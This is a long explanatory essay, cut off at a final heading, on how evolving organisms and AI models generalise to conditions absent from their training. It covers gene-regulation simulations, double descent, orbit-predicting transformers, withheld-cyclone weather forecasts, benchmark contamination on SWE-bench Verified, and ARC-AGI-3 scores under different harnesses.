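A varied past isn't always enough to prepare animals for new conditions. In *How evolution learns to generalise*, Kouvaris, Clune and colleagues (2017) simulated a network of genes that switch one another on and off, and so turn a starting pattern of gene activity into an adult form. They defined eight target forms, drawn as insects with different combinations of antennae, wings and other features. The network evolved towards three of these targets in turn, and the other five never affected its fitness. To test what the network had learned, they fixed its connections, started it from 5,000 random patterns and counted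 the adult forms it produced.

The outcome depended on how often the target changed. When it changed every two generations, the network settled on a compromise that matched none of the three targets. When it changed every 4 million generations, the network produced only the first target. When it changed every 40,000 generations, the network produced all three and occasionally some of the withheld forms, but it strongly favoured the three targets. Over time, its match to all eight forms improved and then got worse while its match to the three targets was still improving. Machine-learning researchers call this overfitting, which happens when a model learns accidental details of its examples along with the pattern.

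The best remedy was to make connections costly. Fitness became

fitness = ½(1 + P·S/N) − λ · (average of |bᵢⱼ|)

where P is the adult form and S the target, each a list of N numbers, and P·S/N measures how well they match, from −1 to 1. The strength of the connection between genes i and j is bᵢⱼ, and λ sets the cost. With λ at 0.22, the network lost its unnecessary connections and produced all eight forms. At 0.4 the cost was so high that it learned nothing.

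The three targets contained some coincidences, such as two features that happened to appear together. Connections that reproduced a coincidence raised fitness only a little, so a modest penalty on connections was enough to remove them, while connections that held a single feature together raised fitness a great deal and stayed. This required no foresight, because the penalty applied in every generation.

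Penalising connections suited the targets that Kouvaris and colleagues chose, because the features varied independently and the network didn't need links between them. If long wings only worked with a long tail, a strong penalty could remove a link that mattered. Even when a network can produce all eight forms, selection still has to find the one that a new environment requires, though it found the withheld forms sooner when connections had been penalised.

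### Double descent and complex organisms

Those simulations favour simple networks. Frank (2026), in *Generalization as the great leap in evolvability*, published in the journal *Evolution*, predicts nearly the opposite, that organisms with more complex gene regulation will generalise better. In his example, one nervous system recognises only the exact outline of a rattlesnake, while another recognises snakes in general.

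The prediction comes from double descent, a pattern that machine-learning researchers found when they made models larger. Suppose a model must learn a curve from ten slightly inaccurate measurements, and we can choose how many parameters (adjustable numbers) it has.

1. With two parameters it can draw only a straight line, which misses the curve, so it makes large errors on new points.
2. With four or five it can follow the general shape, and its errors on new points fall.
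3. With ten it can pass exactly through every measurement, but in only one way. It has to reproduce all the inaccuracies, so it swings wildly between the points, and its errors on new points reach a peak.
4. With a thousand it can pass through every measurement in endlessly many ways. Training tends to find a smooth one, and the errors on new points fall again.

A small example shows why training might lead to simple solutions. Suppose a model adds two weights, a and b, and the total must be 2 to match the data. The pair a = 100 and b = −98 fits, but gradient descent starting from zero raises both weights equally and stops at a = 1 and b = 1, the smallest solution. Frank adds that simple solutions often occupy larger regions of the space of possible settings, so a search is more likely to find one. Spare parameters also let a model keep accidental details separate from the real pattern.

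Frank then translates each element into biology. Regulatory connections between genes are the parameters, past environments are the training data, selection is the training method and new environments are the test. Yeast, whose gene regulation is more complex than that of most bacteria, should therefore generalise better than bacteria, and multicellular organisms better than single cells. Double descent can also occur during training, when a large model first improves on new cases, then gets worse and then improves again, so he predicts that older regulatory circuits will generalise better than recent ones.

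The article contains no new data or simulations, and its translation from gradient descent to biology is uncertain at several points. Gradient descent more or less stops once it reaches a = 1 and b = 1, but genes keep mutating, so a population could drift to a = 5 and b = −3 without losing fitness. The argument about larger regions carries over to biology better, because it also applies to a random search.

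The results of Kouvaris and colleagues don't refute the prediction, because their simulations changed the penalty on connections, not the size of the network. In machine learning, a very large model with a penalty on large weights often does well. But Frank assumes that biology tends not to penalise complexity strongly, and in the simulations full generalisation came from the penalty. Kouvaris and colleagues also reported no second improvement on withheld forms when evolution continued without the penalty.

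An easy test would be to rerun their simulation with larger and larger networks and the same three targets. If the theory is right, errors on the withheld forms should rise to a peak and then fall as the number of connections grows. Biologists could also add regulatory connections to some strains of yeast, let all the strains evolve in a few environments, and measure growth in a withheld one before new mutations have time to spread. Comparing yeast with bacteria would be harder to interpret, since they differ in many ways besides regulation and the same environment may not be equally new to both.

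Hatchling sea turtles don't fit the prediction about age well. Sea turtles have existed for more than 100 million years, so their way of finding the sea is presumably old, yet streetlights can still lead hatchlings in the wrong direction. One failure can't refute a claim about averages, though. Even if the whole theory is right, it doesn't explain why humans build rockets and beavers don't, because the two species have gene regulation of roughly similar complexity.

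### Survivors and extinct lineages

Lehman and colleagues argue that evolution as a whole, rather than any one genome, copes with the unforeseen. They use the economics term Knightian uncertainty for situations in which nobody can assign probabilities because nobody has thought of the possibilities. In their account, evolution keeps producing varied organisms, each in effect a bet on how to survive, and over time the failures die out. Each new adaptation also puts other species in a situation they have never met, so what it takes to survive keeps changing. Evolution can also revise any part of an organism, including how it learns.

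They call this strategy "diversify-and-filter" and contrast it with "anticipate-and-train", in which developers collect the situations they can think of, train one model on them and hope that it generalises. They think the mathematics of reinforcement learning encourages the second approach. A standard goal is to maximise the expected value of

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

where R₁, R₂ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and γ is a number below 1. With γ at 0.99, a disaster 1,000 steps away counts for about 0.00004 of what it would count for now. The standard theory also assumes that the world in which a system works is the one in which it trained. More elaborate versions allow for change, but researchers have to specify in advance what kinds of change to expect. By contrast, a lineage can fail after millions of years because of a weakness that never mattered before.

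This is a fair description of the mathematics, but it doesn't show that trained models must fail in new conditions. Selection doesn't reward success in future environments either. The mussels' ancestors were selected for surviving in the conditions of their own time, and the traits that suited their descendants to the Great Lakes were a by-product. A model's ability to generalise could likewise be a by-product of training. Lehman and colleagues accept that very broad training data and large networks produce impressive results, but doubt that they are enough to handle truly unforeseen conditions.

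Another objection is that examples such as the zebra mussel leave out the lineages that went extinct. Zebra mussels are famous because they succeeded. In the 1990s, ecologists proposed a rough rule that one introduced species in ten establishes itself, and one in ten of those becomes a pest. Actual rates vary widely, but the rule implies about 99 less successful introductions for every one like the zebra mussel's. Biologists commonly estimate that more than 99% of all species that ever lived are extinct.

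Lehman and colleagues account for extinction, since removing failures is half of their mechanism. They mention the trilobites, which lasted for more than 200 million years and then died out, partly because of better-adapted predators such as early jawed fish. But the role of extinction makes the comparison with AI uneven, because it sets one trained model against a process that could lose nearly everything it produced and still continue. Developers could copy the process by training many different models and keeping those that cope with surprises, as the paper suggests, but they would have to accept many failures.

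Survival also doesn't prove robustness. If each of a million lineages had a 1% chance of surviving a catastrophe by luck alone, about 10,000 would survive, and they would be no better prepared for the next one. To show that the filter selects for robustness, biologists would need evidence that older lineages are less likely to die out. Lehman and colleagues assume something like this when they appeal to the Lindy effect, the idea that whatever has lasted a long time will probably last longer. In 1973 the biologist Leigh Van Valen examined the fossil records of many groups and found that, within a group, a lineage's risk of extinction hardly depended on its age. Later studies found that older lineages were less likely to die out in some groups, so the fossil record gives the idea only mixed support.

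## Whether models learn laws that hold beyond their observations

A species that does well in conditions its ancestors never met usually does so because the new conditions resemble the old ones in some way. A shared physical law can connect two domains more strongly than resemblance does. A dropped stone and the Moon look nothing alike, but gravity acts on both in the same way, so measurements of falling stones contain information about the Moon. A learner can use that information only if it finds the law of gravity, but many other rules fit the same measurements.

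### Gravity near the ground and at the Moon

Suppose a learner has measurements of g, the acceleration of a falling object, from the ground up to 10 kilometres, roughly the height at which airliners fly. According to Newton, g weakens with the square of the distance from the Earth's centre. If g₀ is its value at the ground, 9.81 metres per second squared, and R is the Earth's radius, 6,371 kilometres, then at height h

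g(h) = g₀ · (R / (R + h))²

At 10 kilometres the fraction is 6,371/6,381, and its square is 0.9969, so g falls by only 0.31%, to about 9.78. If the measurements are accurate to 1%, a constant, a straight line and the inverse-square law all fit them.

The Moon is about 60 Earth radii from the Earth's centre, so it is 59 radii, or about 376,000 kilometres, above the ground. At that height, the constant still gives 9.81 m/s². The straight line falls by 0.0307 for every 10 kilometres, or about 1,155 over the whole distance, so it gives about −1,145, which would mean that the Earth pushes the Moon away. The inverse-square law gives 9.81/60², or 0.0027.

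| Rule | g at the ground | g at 10 km | g at the Moon's distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 9.81 | 9.81 | 9.81 |
| Straight line | 9.81 | 9.78 | about −1,150 |
| Inverse-square | 9.81 | 9.78 | 0.0027 |

Only the last is right. The Moon orbits the Earth in T = 27.3 days at a distance r of about 384,000 kilometres. An object on a circular path accelerates at 4π²r/T², which for the Moon is 0.0027 metres per second squared. Newton made essentially this comparison.

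More precise data would help up to a point. Measurements accurate to 0.1% would rule out a constant g. But between the ground and 10 kilometres, the straight line and the inverse-square law never differ by more than about two parts in a million. Good instruments can detect that difference, though uneven rock underground changes g by more. Even if the line were ruled out, other curves would still fit. For example, an exponential curve that starts falling at the same rate would also stay within about two parts in a million of the true value up to 10 kilometres, but it would be practically zero at the Moon.

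A wider range of distances helps identify the law far more than extra precision does. Saturn is about 25 times as far from the Sun as Mercury is, and Johannes Kepler found that T² is proportional to r³ across the planets. Substituting this into 4π²r/T² gives an acceleration proportional to r/r³, or 1/r², which no straight line comes close to fitting across all the planets.

A preference for simple laws can mislead a learner when the measurements are imprecise. The constant is the simplest of the three rules, so a learner with 1% measurements would choose it and be wrong about the Moon. Once the data rule out the constant, the same preference leads to the right answer, the inverse-square law. Surveyors can measure R separately, so this law has one number to fit, while the line has two.

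Even the correct formula for g above the ground fails below it. At the centre of the Earth it makes g infinite, but the true value is zero because the surrounding rock pulls equally in every direction. Newton's law gives the correct value if someone applies it to each piece of rock and adds up the results. A learner that had found only this formula would predict g correctly at the Moon but not in a deep mine.

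### Predicting Brahe's journal

In the late 1500s, the Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe carefully recorded the positions of the planets but never worked out the laws behind them. Kepler later used these records to show that planets move in ellipses, and Newton explained the ellipses with gravity. If Anyone Builds It imagines an AI that is trained only on texts from before the end of 1601, has never come across Brahe, and has to predict each entry in his journal. From Earth, Mars sometimes appears to stop and move backwards for a while. An AI that could work out when this would happen would make better predictions, so gradient descent would strengthen the parts of it that helped it do so.

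We can calculate the size of this incentive. Suppose one model can place Mars only to within a degree and spreads its probability evenly over the 60 arcminutes in that degree. A model that puts all its probability on the right arcminute gives the correct entry 60 times as much, which lowers the loss by ln 60, or about 4.1, for every entry. Brahe could not make such predictions himself, but that does not affect the loss. This is why the site concludes that training on human records could, in principle, let an AI surpass the people who wrote them.

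The thought experiment leaves open whether training would find the law. Gradient descent strengthens parts of a model that already improve its predictions, and rules other than the true law would improve them too. Ancient astronomers predicted the positions of the planets by combining circles, and enough circles can match any repeating path as closely as one likes. A model trained on the same journal entries many times might memorise them. Kepler's ellipses also predict the position of Mars without any mention of force, so a model trained on the journal would gain little from going on to learn Newton's law, which, unlike the ellipses, also applies to falling stones.

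*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) describes a system fitted to the positions of Mars that did well once it was restricted to the kinds of orbit Kepler had in mind. It correctly found that the orbit isn't a circle, although it didn't reconstruct every detail. Kepler didn't search through every possible curve either, but the restriction arguably already contained part of his insight.

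*If Anyone Builds It* treats whether current architectures and training methods are adequate as a separate question. It says language models are "not quite there yet" and cites experiments on orbits as an example.

### Ten million solar systems

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, ran a close version of the thought experiment, using simulated planets instead of Brahe's journal. They used Newton's laws to generate 10 million sequences, each for a different solar system with a star and up to ten planets, and recorded positions at intervals of a week or six months. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a token. A transformer with 109 million weights then learned to predict the next position.

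The model's predictions were very accurate for solar systems outside its training data. Its average squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming that the planet stays where it is.

Vafa and colleagues then used what they call an inductive bias probe to find out whether the model had learned Newtonian mechanics or only the shapes of orbits. In Newtonian mechanics, a planet's future motion depends on its state, meaning the masses, relative positions and relative velocities involved. The researchers made 100 small datasets, and in each one the correct answer for an orbit was a different weighted sum of the numbers in its state. They trained a separate copy of the model on each dataset and recorded its answers for other orbits. As the no-free-lunch theorem implies, the examples alone could not determine those answers, so the answers reveal the model's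 inductive bias. For two inputs xᵢ and xⱼ, the probe calculates

I(xᵢ, xⱼ) = −E_D [ (m_D(xᵢ) − m_D(xⱼ))² ]

where m_D is the copy trained on dataset D and E_D is the average over all the datasets. The result is close to zero if the copies give both inputs nearly the same answer, and strongly negative if they don't. If the model relied on the Newtonian state, orbits in similar states would score near zero and orbits in very different states would not. The researchers compared the scores with those of a simple learner that received the true state. The transformer often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones.

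They also trained the model to predict the force itself. Newton's law for a planet of mass m₁ and a star of mass m₂ at distance r is

F = G · m₁m₂ / r²

where G is a constant. The model received the correct force at 1% of the points on the orbits of our own solar system and had to supply the rest. Its predictions were poor, although the task was fairly undemanding. The researchers had rescaled the forces so that the largest on each orbit was 1, so the model needed only the direction of the Sun and the way the distance changed.

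In a larger test, the model learned to predict the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems. The researchers then applied symbolic regression, a computer search for a formula that matches a set of numbers, to five samples of its predictions and got a different formula each time. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't include the distance, and another was F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁). As a check, they ran the same search on predictions from a very simple method that had the true state and predicted each force from the two most similar examples. The search recovered Newton's law all five times.

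The strange formulas are weak evidence because symbolic regression always returns a formula, even when no simple law fits. They show that the model's predictions followed no simple law, but not that the model contained five different laws of gravity. Another difficulty is that no learner could have inferred a planet's mass from the main set of orbits, because that mass has almost no effect on the planet's path, just as a hammer and a feather fall together in a vacuum. Vafa and colleagues partly addressed this by giving the model two force values from every test orbit. They also repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of similar mass, whose motion does reveal their masses, and the model still failed to produce Newton's law.

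Large language models have an advantage, since Newton's law appears many times in their training text. Vafa and colleagues tested OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, all released in the first half of 2025. They gave each model 450 positions of a planet and the strength of the force at 10 of them, and asked it to predict the force at the rest. They told the models that the planet was orbiting a sun, but not that the numbers were forces. Most of the predictions for the five solar systems were poor, though symbolic regression on them gave simpler formulas than it had for the orbit model.

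This was a small test, and not every orbit in it could distinguish between laws. In the published sample prompt, the planet's distance from its sun falls only from about 27.0 to 25.6 times the Earth's distance from the Sun between the first and last readings. The force therefore rises by 11%, and a straight line would match it to within about 0.2%. A model that does badly on an orbit like that has a more basic problem than choosing the wrong law, and may not have connected the unexplained numbers with distance at all.

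### Changing what the model finds easy to learn

In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, Vafa said there seemed to be "a long way to go" even for basic mechanics. Part of the shortfall turned out to depend on how the researchers had set up the model. *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) used the same kind of transformer but changed its inductive bias.

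Liu and colleagues began with the bins. A new model starts without the information that bin 3,000 is next to bin 3,001, so it has to learn the geometry of space from its data. They found that the original model had only partly learned it. Inside the model, a circular orbit broke up into four fuzzy clouds of points. This matters because a model can't calculate a force that depends on distance if its distances are wrong.

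A model given ordinary numbers instead of bins made small errors that built up from one prediction to the next, until the predicted planets fell into the star or flew off into space. Adding random noise to the positions during training largely fixed this, because the model learned to handle slightly wrong inputs.

They also varied how many past positions the model could use. Newton's laws need only two. Over a short time Δt, a planet's next position is approximately

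r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t) · Δt²

where a is the acceleration due to gravity. The first two terms carry the planet on in a straight line at its present speed, and the last bends its path towards the star. Given only two positions, a model has to get the acceleration right to predict well.

Liu and colleagues tested what each model had learned by checking how accurately a linear formula could estimate certain quantities from the model's internal numbers. They measured accuracy with R², which is 1 when the estimates are exact.

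| Past positions available | R² for the force | R² for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

With 100 positions, the model apparently fitted an ellipse and continued it, as Kepler would have done. With two, it calculated a force very close to Newton's. But the model with 100 positions predicted orbits more accurately, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. This is a problem for the argument from Brahe's journal, because training that rewarded only accurate prediction would have favoured Kepler's method over Newton's.

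Liu and colleagues expect a model that has learned forces to do better on orbits unlike any in its training data, but they present this as speculation. Their orbits all had a central star of the same mass, so the model never had to learn how the force depends on mass. People who already knew Newton's laws also chose to limit the model to two positions. Liu and colleagues defend this limit as a very general assumption, since much of physics depends only on the immediate past. It is weaker than the assumption Lemos and colleagues made in 2023, when they recovered the law of gravity from orbital data with a network that had Newton's laws of motion built in.

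*The Observer Effect in World Models* (Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) argues that the kind of model Vafa tested learns more physics than his probe can detect. The probe trains the model further, which changes its weights, so a poor result may reflect damage from the test. When the researchers repeated the orbit experiment, this extra training made the model discard speed and distance, which vary along an orbit, and rely on constants such as mass. They then used a linear formula to read the force from the model's internal numbers without changing the weights. These readings followed the inverse-square law with a correlation above 0.90, even under conditions outside the training range. After the extra training, the correlation was about 0.05.

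Vafa and colleagues had already given a reason for caution about such readings, which is that a model can contain information without using it. A photograph of a planet's path also contains what a physicist needs to work out the force. Both findings may be correct. But information about forces is of limited use in a new domain if it disappears as soon as someone trains the model on a new task.

*Where Structure Enters a World Model* (2026) studies planetary motion using a training method in which a model learns from the changes between successive observations. It separately tests whether the model can predict the motion, learn forces from a few labelled examples, and reuse what it has learned about forces on changed orbits. A model that only continues ellipses could do well at predicting the motion, so the test on changed orbits is a better guide to how it would handle orbits unlike those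 in its training data.

### Cyclones stronger than any in the data

*Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar test on records of real weather. A gray swan is an event that is physically possible but so rare that the records contain no example. The researchers removed strong cyclones from the training data of FourCastNet, an AI weather model, so that those storms would be gray swans for the model.

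Cyclones are stronger when the air pressure at their centre is lower. From the records for 1979 to 2015, the researchers removed every sample in which the pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals. This removed a quarter of the data, including almost all cyclones in Categories 3 to 5. For comparison, they made a second version of the data, removing the same amount but keeping the strong cyclones. They trained the model five times on each version, from different starting weights, and tested it on 20 cyclones from 2018 to 2023 whose pressure had fallen below 970 hectopascals, which they counted as Category 5.

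The versions trained on strong cyclones forecast these storms fairly well but somewhat underestimated their strength. The version trained without strong cyclones forecast pressures that barely went below 980 hectopascals. When a forecast began with a storm already stronger than any tropical cyclone in its training data, this version predicted that the storm would weaken. In 2023, for example, Hurricane Lee's winds rose by 140 kilometres per hour in a single day, but all of this version's forecasts had Lee weakening at first, and in none did the pressure fall below 980 hectopascals within five days.

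A forecast like that is dangerous because it predicts a weaker storm and gives no sign of being wrong. The usual accuracy scores would not have exposed the problem, since all three versions forecast global weather about equally well. They also forecast Category 1 and 2 cyclones about equally well.

The model did much better when the researchers removed strong cyclones from only one ocean. Versions trained without strong storms in the western Pacific, or without those in the North Atlantic, correctly predicted that every Category 5 storm they were tested on in that ocean would intensify, and many of their forecasts went well below 970 hPa. For 3 of the 13 Pacific storms, the forecasts were about as good as those of a model trained on all the data. Overall they were worse than that model's, perhaps because the training data contained fewer strong storms. The western Pacific accounted for about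 half of the cyclones removed in the main experiment.

Storms outside the tropics did not help the model in this way, even though many in the training data had pressures below 988 hPa. They draw their energy mainly from temperature differences between air masses, while tropical cyclones draw theirs from water vapour that condenses as warm air rises. Low pressure is also much less closely linked to strong winds outside the tropics. This model learned more from storms in another ocean that worked the same way than from storms with the same pressure that worked differently.

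The experiment also shows that a model can make fairly good forecasts without respecting the physics. In a real cyclone, above the layer of air nearest the ground, the inward push of the pressure roughly balances the effects of the wind's circular motion and the Earth's rotation:

g · ∂Z/∂r = V²/r + f·V

Here V is the wind speed, r is the distance from the centre, Z is the height at which the air has a given pressure, and f depends on latitude. Even the forecasts of the version trained on all the data broke this relation within about 200 kilometres of the centre. That version had presumably learned how strong cyclones usually behave, which is enough to forecast them as long as the training data include some.

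Sun and colleagues had the resources to test only one model, FourCastNet, which is an early one. They expect other models to fail in the same way because those models learn in the same way, but this is a conjecture. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) assesses three newer models, GenCast, FourCastNet 3 and FGN, on 178 tropical cyclones. The operational AI models beat a leading physics-based system, and their relative advantage was greater near cyclones than over the globe as a whole. But these models had strong cyclones in their training data, so their success doesn't show whether a model can forecast strong storms withheld from its training. Sun and colleagues suggest, as one remedy, simulating stronger storms with a physics-based model and adding them to the training data. An AI model could then forecast such storms without extrapolating, because people would already have done the extrapolation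 with the known equations.

### Swinging objects in generated video

A video model has to learn physics from pixels. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) cites earlier tests in which larger models were no better at extending basic mechanics beyond their training data. Their videos instead copied the most similar training example. A model trained only on slow balls, for instance, might show a fast ball slowing down, much as FourCastNet underestimated storms stronger than those it had trained on. The paper also reports that one can use a video model's internal numbers to read physical quantities and tell plausible motion from implausible, even when the videos it generates break physical laws. As with the orbit models, the information can be present inside the model without controlling its output.

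*Physical Laws without Physics Loss?* (2026) tests whether video models learn physical laws from simple scenes in which an earthquake shakes a support and the object hanging from it swings. The researchers trained six existing models on these scenes, with no penalty for breaking a physical law, and measured the object's position in millimetres. They counted a law as learned only if the motion obeyed it in cases the model had not seen.

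By this standard, the model learned a nonlinear law, meaning one in which the response is not proportional to the shaking, even though the nonlinear terms made up only 0.74% of the squared displacement in the training videos. That is encouraging, because the learner in the gravity example also has to notice a very small effect, the 0.31% fall in g over the first 10 kilometres. But a case the model hasn't seen may still resemble its training data, and finding a small effect in such a case is much easier than predicting correctly at 60 Earth radii.

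The models also failed to make the object swing properly when they started from a single frame. A still frame shows where the object is but not how fast it is moving, so even the exact law can't determine where it will go next. The paper therefore separates learning a law from working out the scene's current state and from carrying that state forward through a longer video.

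## How models do on tasks designed to be new

The researchers who withheld strong cyclones or generated their own solar systems knew what their models' training data left out. Outsiders can't know this about the leading language models, whose makers keep the training data secret. But outsiders can still choose tasks whose answers are very unlikely to be in that data.

Test designers usually keep the problems unpublished, so a model can't have read the answers online. This protection weakens with use, because testing a company's model normally means sending the problems to the company's servers.

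Testers can also use problems that appeared after a model's knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training data end. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI reports that its model GPT-5.6 Sol beat a daily challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a computer game released after the model's cutoff. The model can't have read a guide to that game, but it may have read hundreds of guides to the original Slay the Spire, so a recent task can still be of a very familiar kind.

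A more demanding method is to invent a task and hide its rules, so that the model has to discover them by acting.

### Contamination

Contamination means that test problems or their answers were in a model's training data. A score on a contaminated test reflects both memory and skill, and readers can't tell from the score alone how much of each.

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real faults and missing features in open-source software. A model receives a description of the problem and the code as it was before programmers fixed it, and has to write a change that passes tests it can't see. OpenAI published the set in 2024, and AI developers soon quoted scores on it whenever they released a model. But programmers had already fixed all these problems in public, and AI developers train models on public code.

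*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how OpenAI looked for contamination by having GPT-5 question three other models about each problem over 15 turns, varying its approach. All three could reproduce some of the original fixes or problem descriptions word for word. Gemini 3 Flash produced one fix, including line numbers, when given only the problem's ID. Claude Opus 4.5 recalled a programmer's comment from the code.

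OpenAI had first become suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that looked almost impossible. The tests for one problem required a setting called "edit_only", which its description didn't mention. In its written reasoning, the model recalled that this setting had appeared in about version 4.1 of Django, the software it was repairing.

This kind of audit can show contamination but can't rule it out. A model that reproduces a long fix exactly was almost certainly trained on it, but a model that fails to may still have been trained on the fix and retain enough of it to help.

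Unfair tests lowered scores. OpenAI examined 138 problems that an earlier model, o3, had not solved consistently, and found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). Many of the tests required details that nobody had specified, so they rejected correct solutions. If those 82 problems were impossible without inside knowledge, a model that solved everything else would score 83.6%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, which would have left little room to improve without such knowledge. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, and the research organisation Epoch AI now labels it "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*.

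### A game without instructions

Keeping test problems secret is of limited use if a model can practise on close copies of them. This was a problem for ARC-AGI, a series of tests that the AI researcher François Chollet began in 2019. In the first two versions, the solver studies a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid in each pair into the other, and applies it to a new grid. The official problems were private but resembled the public ones, so a developer could use a model to generate millions of similar puzzles, check the solutions automatically and train on them.

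The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, believes that something like this happened, whether or not anyone intended it. Its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports, as one piece of evidence, that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think was given grids of plain numbers but reasoned about 3 as green and 6 as magenta. ARC puzzles use those colours, but the prompt mentioned neither the colours nor ARC.

The third version, ARC-AGI-3, replaces the puzzles with 135 small games. Anyone can play 25 of them. The other 110 are private, and the designers deliberately gave them different mechanics. None of the games use letters, numbers or familiar symbols such as keys. They rely only on what psychologists call core knowledge, such as the idea that objects persist, simple geometry, basic physics and the recognition that some things pursue goals. To test for novelty, the designers treated two games as probably too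 similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate programs combined.

In the public game ls20, the player sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells and has a few keys, with no explanation of what they do. The player learns by pressing them that they move something around a map. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) describes the hidden task, which is to bring a symbol to a matching object. The symbol has to change several times on the way, so the player has to find out what changes it and plan a route. In the last level, as *Memento 3* (2026) explains, the player can see only the nearby part of the map. Random key presses win the first level about once in 355 attempts, but that level is meant to be easy.

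The score depends on how many actions a player needs. If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the AI takes a, the AI's score for that level is

S = min(1.15, (h/a)²)

An AI that takes twice as many actions as the human baseline therefore gets 25%. Official runs stop at five times the baseline, where the score would be 4%. Later levels count for more, so the weights in a game with five levels are 1/15, 2/15, 3/15, 4/15 and 5/15. An AI that matches the baseline on the first three levels, takes twice as many actions on the fourth and fails the fifth would score (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25)/15, or about 47%.

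Counting actions matters because an AI can win some games just by trying enough moves. The winner of a 2025 preview competition finished 18 levels but used 255,964 actions, mostly to search for moves that changed the screen.

ARC Prize reports that humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten members of the public who tried each game finished every level, and often six or more did. A typical person would score well below 100%. OpenAI estimates from the official records of play that the average tester scored 48%. OpenAI had an interest in a low figure, but some testers failed each of the harder games, so the average can't have been close to 100%.

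### From half a per cent to 99.9

These are scores on private games, from the ARC-AGI-3 paper and ARC Prize's pages on *Claude Opus 5* (2026) and *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*:

| Date in 2026 | Model | Conditions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | official test at release, as rescored in April | 0.50% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | official test | 30.16% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard harness | 62.7% |
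| September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter harness | 99.9% |

A harness is the software that connects a model to a task. In these games it passes each screen to the model, carries out the move the model chooses and controls how much of the earlier play the model can still see. This last job is very important because the model's weights don't change during a game, so whatever it learns about the rules has to stay in its input.

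GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with the same weights, when OpenAI kept the model's private reasoning between moves and had it summarise long histories. The official harness discarded that reasoning after every move and, once the record became too long, removed the oldest moves as well. The model therefore had to work out the game again at each turn from its past moves and brief notes.

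The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model has to write down whatever it needs to remember. Astra's 62.7% can therefore be compared directly with other models' scores on that harness. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for Astra to keep its hidden reasoning and shorten long histories, so the 99.9% shows how well Astra can learn these games with the memory it would normally have. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compare the 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. The fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7%, which came from the same harness.

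The higher figure is arguably the better measure of whether a model can learn an unfamiliar domain, since nobody would test a person by erasing their thoughts after each move. Keeping a model's reasoning also gives it no information about any particular game, whereas some harnesses built for ARC-AGI-3 do provide such information. With one of these harnesses, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but stayed at 0% on another game. Where the score rose, the people who wrote the harness had supplied most of the relevant insight.

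Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports a different doubt, that Astra's record scores came more from heavy prompt optimisation than from general intelligence. This explanation is hard to reconcile with the official prompt ARC Prize published in the spring, which began "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win" and gave no strategy.

Astra also learned from little experience. With the Provider Adapter and its highest reasoning setting, it needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to keep needing more exploration than people, and says it was wrong. But the score doesn't count how much reasoning the model does. The run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817, or about $342 for each of the 55 games, while ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 per game attempted.

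In a separate test, researchers let Astra run code, and it wrote its own tools. In a maze with guards, it started with a program for finding routes, then added rules for combat and a model of how the patrols moved. Another program compared its predictions with what happened on the screen. This is much like the generation, selection and accumulation that Byrnes describes, although it all took place within one short game.

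### How new were the games?

Astra is very unlikely to have memorised solutions, because the games were private, but it may have been trained on similar games. The format had been public since the preview in July 2025, and a developer could have generated thousands of such games for reinforcement learning. The Decoder notes that Anthropic hasn't explained Opus 5's jump to 30.16%, and considers targeted data and reinforcement learning plausible causes. OpenAI keeps its training data secret too.

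Such practice wouldn't reveal the rules of a private game, but it could teach useful habits, such as trying each key once and watching what moves. People also bring these habits from other games. If the models learned to explore small grid games this way, the results are weaker evidence about how they would do in laboratories or on other planets. A better test would use a new format first announced after the model's training ended.

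Even for a model without special practice, the games are easier to learn than most unfamiliar domains. The rules are new, but a player can gather evidence about them immediately, and the same action in the same state always has the same result. The rules also involve concepts such as movement, rotation and collision, which training data describe in many forms. ARC Prize warns that the games are closed and predictable, and says it is not claiming that Astra has general intelligence.

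The games are still difficult for smaller systems. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*, a paper from November 2026, reports a score of 16.53 on the hidden games of the ARC Prize competition, where a system has one graphics processor, nine hours and no internet connection. It argues that the main obstacle is perceiving what is on the grid, not planning what to do. The ARC-AGI-3 paper had concluded that perception was not the main obstacle for leading models, because some of them could win when given a hand-written strategy. Both could be right, since perception may be the main obstacle only for smaller models.

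### Unsolved problems in mathematics

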